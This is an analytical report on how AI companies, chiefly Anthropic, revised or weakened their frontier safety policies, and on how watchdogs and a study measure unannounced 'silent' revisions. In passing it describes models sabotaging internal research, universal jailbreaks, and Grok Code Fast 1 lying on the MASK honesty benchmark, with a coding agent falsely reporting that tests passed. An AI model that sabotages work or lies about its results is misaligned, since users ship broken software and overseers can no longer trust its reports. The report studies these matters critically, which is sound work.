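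Anthropic gave up that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In the full changelog, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges this and explains that keeping the promise "would add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. However, Anthropic's web page of revisions lists "minor updates" for the same version. The entry mentions a new commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level, but not the commitment it replaced.

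The omission became a news story in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having met its original promise on ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised both capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching that level. The policy in force had the thresholds but not the detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, because changes need the board's approval. After publication, Obsolete clarified that a redline linked from the page did discuss the change. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but where a reporter writing about the promise could overlook it.

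Anthropic made the second change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard describes which attackers the company should be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Version 2.2 excluded more insiders from the standard, including staff with access to systems that process the weights. The number of people this exclusion covers is not public.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate research, Anthropic worried mainly that the model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

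This argument is reasonable for amateur bioweapons but less convincing for research models, because a rival or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own programme, with fewer precautions. A standard that excludes insiders may also fail to cover some outsiders, since criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account.

The timing of the change was worse than the argument for it, because Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 standard just before applying it for the first time, to Opus 4. Anthropic may have met the old standard too, and no public evidence shows otherwise. But the edit was material because it changed which attackers Anthropic had to defend against, and Anthropic described it on its website as an amendment to a footnote.

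### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Until then, the policy had implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels" before Anthropic trained or deployed a potentially catastrophic model. The original wording was more explicit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

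Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduces a split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Much stronger protection against theft by states now appears only among the recommendations.

The argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on every developer, not only Anthropic. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it thought it likely.

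In its announcement, Anthropic added that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time such measures became necessary. By 2026 it judged that politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

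Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to use. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are available before such studies finish.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the earlier policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell short of the thresholds, Gallagher reports. The people assessing the models worked for Anthropic, and a finding of danger could have forced the company into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

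On 10 February 2026, two weeks before releasing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case on how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, so a suspicious reader could conclude that the company cancelled this obligation just as it was about to apply. But Anthropic was already publishing a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that addressed similar questions.

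Karnofsky argues that binding thresholds push a company to find its models safe. If he is right, readers should put a little less trust in Anthropic's earlier findings that its models fell short of a threshold, and in similar findings by companies whose thresholds are still binding. Independent testing would relieve that pressure without weakening the promise, but Anthropic chose to weaken the promise and work towards outside review.

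### How firm the promise had been

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund traced through the policy's footnotes in an assessment published by GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version it broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky stresses that the policy had always contained such language, but accepts that people could easily get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

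According to GovAI, many people thought Anthropic had made a firmer promise than it had, and Anthropic failed to correct them. The company benefited from that reputation. When it dropped the promise, some people complained that it had made the commitment look more binding than it was, which also gave them less reason to trust its new commitments.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, regards the old policy as the strongest commitment any frontier developer had made. She thinks it failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and she expects the rest of the industry to weaken its commitments too. She cites a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that got in the way of returns.

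GovAI's reviewers also disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company won't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

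This argument is persuasive on whether to keep a promise that nobody inside the company expects to honour, but it leaves open how much should replace it. The same reviewers listed fairly easy commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argued that a company which blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had. They recognised that a pause would have alerted the public in a way that a report does not. If Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptably high and carries on, few people will react as they would if it stopped.

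The long explanation also had gaps. GovAI found that version 3.0 had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories without giving a reason, and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic's website offers redlines for several smaller revisions but none for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a list matching each old commitment to its replacement would have let readers find such removals without comparing the versions themselves.

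### Additions, later versions and an actual delay

Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange for the weaker commitment. Besides the periodic risk reports, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review of the reports in some circumstances. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor had adopted at a similar cost.

Anthropic has so far kept a good record of its roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves each former goal with its original wording and target date. One goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic recorded it as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can compare the claimed result with the original goal, although Anthropic also decides whether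 it has succeeded.

Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that serious. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, but that review may be private.

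Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. In its July policy, Anthropic commits that if it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delay if all the relevant competitors can make such a case and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies to a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

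Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the old commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, but did not require it to. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a well-supported team cause harm far beyond COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to replace scarce world-class specialists, but the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Requiring the model to replace specialists makes the threshold harder to reach, while lowering the level of harm makes it easier. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", but did not say whether the threshold is harder or easier to reach overall.

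Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy slightly weakened a promise to its own staff. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company, which is plausible. But the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted report. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version, at least at a high level. Anthropic listed both changes in the changelog, and its August risk report has a section on revisions since the previous edition.

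In June 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Then, on 30 November, it slowed down alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, added that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

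In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A delay of some weeks is consistent with that. It shows that a developer can slow down without having promised to, and that some delay was feasible even for a developer acting alone. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders have lost a standard for judging the decision. Under the old policy they could ask whether Anthropic had met the requirements for resuming, whereas now Anthropic decides when it is satisfied.

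### A separate policy for the law

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirement that large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

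The compliance framework covers more subjects than version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, including cyberattacks and the radiological and nuclear risks that Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. But Gallagher found that the framework contains far fewer obligations, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law applied to this vaguer document and not to the voluntary policy, which contained the detailed commitments.

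A company has a sensible reason to separate its safety ambitions from its legal duties. If every ambition in a safety policy became a legal duty, its lawyers would advise it to have fewer ambitions. The drawback of separating them became visible in February, when Anthropic openly abandoned its promise to pause. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would ensure that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". That statement holds, because the promise was not a transparency practice and Anthropic dropped it publicly. But a reader who took the statement to mean that the law now secured Anthropic's main safety promises would have been wrong.

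Outsiders also have to track two policies instead of one. Anthropic keeps every past version of the voluntary policy on its website. Old versions of a compliance framework matter at least as much, because without the earlier wording nobody can show that a company has weakened a text the law requires it to follow.

### Rules set aside without an edit

xAI published its first draft framework in February 2025, with placeholders for much of the content. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline that the company had accepted at Seoul. As Gallagher describes it, this version contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

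xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to this, since MASK tests what a model asserts under pressure, and a programmer mostly wants working code. But a coding agent also runs commands and reports on its own work, and a user who gets a false report that the tests passed may put broken software into service. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for such models, it could have written an exemption into the framework a week earlier and given its reasons.

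A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That satisfies the rule, but being one percentage point below the limit makes little difference to anyone relying on the model's honesty. A threshold tied to a single public benchmark is also weak because a developer can aim for the pass mark.

OpenAI had a similar dispute over another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher reports that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work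 autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear.

Someone comparing two versions of the policy would not have seen a change in either case. Outsiders found the problem by checking a released model against the rule, which was possible only because the results were public. Readers therefore learn less from an unannounced exemption than from even a badly labelled edit. They also can't be sure about the rest of the framework, since the company may hold unstated views on the scope of other rules too.

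Outsiders can better assess a weakened promise when the company announces and explains it. GovAI's reviewers changed their minds about version 3.0 because Anthropic had given reasons they could examine, and Gallagher used the same reasons to argue that companies should not write their own standards. Nobody could debate the security footnote until someone had noticed it. Anthropic may have thought that change was minor, or it may have wanted to avoid attention in the week before a major release, and the notice it published fits either explanation. How openly a company explains a change is still a poor guide to how much it gave up. Of all these changes, the most fully explained was the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, which was also the largest commitment any of the three companies gave up.

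## How outsiders track withdrawals, and what their counts show

A few watchdog groups and academics save old versions of safety policies and check for missing reports, and some turn their findings into scores that news outlets cover. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described an index whose reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause. Records of particular changes are generally more reliable than the totals people build from them.

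### From a saved copy to a finding

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, describes its method in detail and tracks the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one.

The first step is to list every version of each document. Zhu began with the developers' own framework pages and version histories, then checked announcement posts and the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Other people's trackers could suggest where to look but never served as the only evidence. Nor did Zhu assume that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version. (Anthropic's policy jumps from 2.2 to 3.0 with nothing in between.)

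The researcher then saves each file exactly as the developer published it, along with its source, its date and a digital fingerprint. Zhu's fingerprints use SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, so anyone who has the file can check that it is the one Zhu studied. A fingerprint can't prove when the developer published the file. A copy that a third party saved at the time helps show that, and fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive.

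Software can do much of the collecting. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard runs Transparency Hub, a website that detects and downloads companies' updated policy documents and lets users compare versions. The site uses AI to check new copies for errors.

Comparing versions takes more judgement. A program can highlight every changed word, but an important change, such as replacing "will" with "may", can be hard to spot among the dozens of harmless ones produced by renumbering a section. Zhu therefore traced commitments instead of words, counting any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, including plain descriptions such as "we test our models". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, then searched the new version for commitments that the old one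 lacked.

Next, the researcher decides which changes are material. Zhu counted a change if it altered any of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what happens as a result

When a developer drops an item from a list, Zhu treats the change as material if the list begins with "including", because that wording guaranteed the item, but not if it begins with "for example", because the rule being illustrated stands without the item. This is a sensible convention, although the people who drafted the policies may not have chosen their words so carefully.

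The fifth step is to compare the material changes with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog, a redline or an announcement. Zhu excluded anything an employee published in a personal capacity, so Karnofsky's long post about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not count as an explanation from Anthropic.

Finally, the researcher asks the developer. The Midas Project asked Google about Deep Think and got two answers that were hard to reconcile, which became part of the evidence. Asking also protects companies from researchers' mistakes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes sending draft scores to thirteen companies. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about nineteen of the hundred questions, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Researchers who skip this step may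 well conclude that a disclosure doesn't exist when they only failed to find it.

### What saved copies miss

A company can replace a file without changing its name or version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname in Google's framework, but by late March 2025 Meta had made two material changes to its framework while still calling it version 1.1. It had narrowed the stated scope to exclude models that merely match the most advanced ones. It had also changed "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model. Anyone who checked only for new version numbers would have missed both edits. Saving copies of the file frequently helps detect such edits, but a company could still make a change and reverse it between two copies.

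Some documents are on portals that keep only the latest version. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 has a changelog covering four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but when Zhu collected the files, the first three were no longer on the portal. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories in March 2026. Without the old text, outsiders can't check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

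A report that was never published leaves nothing to save, so a tracker has to start from a list of released models and look for a report on each. Zhu's study leaves out model reports. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the reports on 28 models from nine laboratories into a set of trading cards, partly to show gaps in what the laboratories report. It helps readers find tests that were reported for one model but not the next. But the set is built from published reports, so it has no card for GPT-4.1, which never had a report.

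### The watchdogs

The organisations that track withdrawals are small compared with the companies they watch. They include nonprofits, university groups, volunteers and, in one case, a single person.

The Midas Project describes itself as a watchdog nonprofit. Its Watchtower website logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced changes, and apparent violations of those policies. It also has longer analyses of the disputes over Deep Think, xAI's honesty threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex. Watchtower's main strength is that readers can check these cases one by one. However, Zhu points out that it has no defined measure and does not report how consistently different people would classify the same edit. Watchtower can show that unannounced edits happen, but not what share of all edits they make up.

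The Midas Project also campaigns, and says it works to counter corporate propaganda and advocates for responsible AI development. It has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its campaigning doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to compare its verdicts with the policy text, particularly where it calls something a violation.

The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker assessed whether the sixteen original signatories had kept the promises they made at the 2024 summit. In February 2025, the group announced that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Of these three, Meta had published a framework, xAI had published a draft full of placeholders, and Mistral had published nothing. The results show whether companies met a deadline, not whether they withdrew anything, but they give later researchers a starting point for comparison.

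METR's list of published frameworks also records partial substitutes. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR says that including a document does not mean endorsing it. The list is good for establishing whether a company ever had a policy, but an update date shows only that something changed. METR's comparison of the frameworks' common elements covers their substance but is less suited to tracking one company's edits.

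AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that rated AI companies on safety, appears to have stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates its last update to 15 September 2025, and the last update of a sister site on companies' safety claims to two weeks earlier. Its newsletter stopped at about the same time. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry from around June 2026, still described the newsletter as active and weekly, although the latest issue was nine months old. The Future of Life Institute had been using the project's list of safety research for its own index, so its staff had to add the newer research themselves.

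Other collections have lapsed too. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris began saving the terms of generative AI services in September 2023 as part of a research project, and volunteers took over when the project ended. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* lists 48 services, which the system checked twice a day until 1 December 2025. A developer's disclosure can therefore appear unchanged because nobody is still checking it.

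### A grade for safety as a whole

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes its index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the American scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

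Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer as saying this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

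But the grades don't measure withdrawal well. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and from a D to a D+, in the same edition in which the institute criticised it for weakening its promise. The institute also credited Meta with a more detailed framework. Both judgements can be correct, because a company can explain its methods better while committing to less.

The grades also reflect many things besides disclosure, such as scores on safety benchmarks and military work. Reviewers choose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out why a grade changed. Still, 35 of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition and most of the panel stayed the same, which makes the grades easier to compare over time.

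The index did record one withdrawal directly. The institute surveys companies about things they don't usually publish, such as who tests their models before release and how independent those testers are. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond, and its overall grade dropped from a D to an F. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company that declines loses some credit, and reviewers also have less evidence to work with. It is unclear how much of xAI's drop came from this. The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

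### The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to measure disclosure more directly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this fall as a deterioration, but the scores don't show a 17-point loss of transparency.

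Only nine of the hundred questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers adapted 36 others by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and added 55 new ones. They also deliberately made several harder. A developer used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a reproducible test, it has to publish the code and prompts. A few changes made points easier to earn, such as asking about the five largest data sources instead of all of them. A developer could therefore give the same information in both years and get a much lower score.

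The set of companies also changed in 2025. Among the four new ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points, and Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so by this rough calculation the newcomers account for about half of the fall.

Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, fourteen companies submitted reports on their own practices, and each developer that had also been in the first edition used its report to publish something new. The reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies that the researchers approached agreed to submit one. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources, including Anthropic and Mistral. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate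 for a business that sells to other businesses. (IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, got 95, the highest score in the index's history.)

Declining to submit a report is arguably a withdrawal, since those reports had disclosed new facts. It may have contributed to Mistral's fall of 37 points, the largest of any company. But Anthropic didn't submit a report either and lost only five points, while Meta did submit one and lost 29. Amazon lost two points, Google six and OpenAI fourteen. The losses were concentrated in Mistral and Meta, which together account for about 70% of the points these six companies lost.

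The best evidence of withdrawal is in companies' answers to individual questions. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though its overall score of 66 was the third highest. Fewer companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each that year, too. Disputes about the scoring don't affect this evidence, because the earlier disclosures are on record and the later ones are missing.

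However, only ten of the index's hundred questions are in its sections on model risks and the measures against them. A few others, such as whether the company publishes risk thresholds, are also relevant to safety. Four of the thirteen companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) got credit for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release, while twelve published tests of their models' capabilities. This gap fits the commercial incentives, because good capability scores help sell a product and risk results may help someone sue. But it is weak evidence of change over time, since the questions on risk were also rewritten.

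The 2025 edition is the latest that Zhu cites in a September 2026 study. Another edition with the same questions and most of the same companies would be a much better test of whether disclosure is shrinking.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu's study avoids the problem of changing questions by comparing each document with its own predecessor. The full collection has 43 framework files, including unlabelled replacements. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by those seven, then counted how many material changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account.

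Each change falls into one of three groups if the developer published an account. It is announced if the account lets a reader know that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it changed. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate has a strict version and a lenient one, depending on how it treats the partly announced changes:

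- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes in Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0, when it gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate counts both the silent and the partly announced changes, which gives 58 ÷ 86, or 0.67. The lenient rate counts only the silent ones, which gives 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

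Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model in development became too capable for the security in place. Zhu counts the removal of that promise as announced, because Anthropic's post explained that it was replacing such commitments with more realistic ones. Anthropic had also promised a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, measured as a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months of improvements. The post described the new schedule of risk reports but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger, so this change was partly announced. A third promise, to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than the basic ones, disappeared without any mention.

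The strict reading is sometimes generous to the developer. Anthropic had also said it would delete model weights in certain circumstances, and version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Zhu counts the removal as announced because the post described the general move away from such commitments, though few readers of the post would have guessed that this one was dropped.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
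|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
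| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

For the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the accounts left out 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The gap is large because companies often describe changes by theme. In its changelog, for instance, Microsoft says it was adjusting how often it updates its framework to match regulation, but does not say that the minimum went from one discussion every six months to one every twelve.

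xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. They have no silent revision rate because there is no account to compare the changes with. Awkwardly, this means the company that explains least gets no score instead of the worst one. In the June 2026 revision, xAI replaced its rule about lying on the MASK benchmark with a general statement that it would apply acceptance criteria to each risk, so outsiders now have no number to compare the next model with.

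### Long explanations and lost details

A long account can leave more unsaid than a short one. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but listed only three items separately. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 listed six in 358 words and had the lowest rate of silence of the eight on the strict reading. Accounts with more items tended to leave less unsaid, but eight cases are too few to measure the relationship precisely. On the same reading, itemised changelogs were silent slightly less often than prose announcements (61% against 70%), a difference that could easily be chance.

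Redlines do best, almost by definition, because they mark every edit. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which had five material changes. The redline marked all five, while the two written accounts that Anthropic published with it omitted two of them on the strict reading. Readers of a redline still have to judge which edits matter and whether they make a promise stronger or weaker.

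Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework shows how a company can remove a detail while describing the change as an improvement. The framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates". Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels. Zhu counts this change as partly announced because Google mentioned the definitions but not that this one had become vaguer.

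The old wording's "2x" gave outsiders a figure and a period to measure against, and the new wording has neither, though Google could reply that "2x" was only an example. The change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" may matter just as much. Read literally, the new definition doesn't cover a model able to double the pace of research until someone has used it that way.

OpenAI's changes from its first framework to its second include a similar case. In the first, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. The second has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers this change. The changelog also omits a footnote saying that models fine-tuned from a less dangerous one will not ordinarily need additional safety measures. This is close to the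 change Adler noticed by reading the text.

### Mostly weaker, but with many additions

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and the rest strengthened it. Without Anthropic, the 75% share falls to 67%, so the result does not depend on one company. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these count as changes too, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of the total. Zhu also coded 54 changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and without them, the 75% figure falls to 70%. The count gives every change equal weight, so losing a promise to pause counts the same as a longer gap between two meetings.

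Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. For version 3.1, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

On the lenient reading, though, the rates were almost the same, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely. But they were more likely to mention a commitment without saying how it had changed if they had weakened it.

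### How far to trust the numbers

No human other than the author, Zhu, independently classified the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed many of the results. Zhu checked reliability by rerunning the same model and having two other Claude models classify the changes separately. The classifications agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On that question, agreement for the two other models was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

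After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where a reader draws the line between a vague mention and no mention.

Using Claude also raises a question of independence, because Anthropic makes Claude and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's two revisions. There is no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, but a second team of human coders could settle both concerns using the documents and classifications Zhu has released.

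The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company rewrites one section and changes ten commitments in it, one vague line in the changelog can mean that all ten count as silent changes. When Zhu counted by section, treating a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher rates are more relevant to a reader who cares about a particular promise, and the lower ones to a reader who wants to know which parts of the document to reread.

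Eight revisions are also too few for most comparisons. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five they completed after it. This gives no sign of improvement, but it can't show the law's effect. Nobody has calculated the same rate for comparable documents in other industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

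Leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't prove concealment either, since the new text is public, and in most of these cases so is the old one. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is that no one in a large organisation sees every change, so the people who write the changelog record what they meant to do and miss the rest. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings get vaguer descriptions than strengthenings. The second is that organisations advertise the formal commitments that make them look good and say less about what they loosen. This fits the pattern better, but it doesn't require a deliberate decision to hide anything, because the staff who write the announcement may just be proud of the new measures they worked on. To tell these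 explanations apart, researchers would need drafts of the changelogs and records of the discussions behind them, which none of the trackers has.

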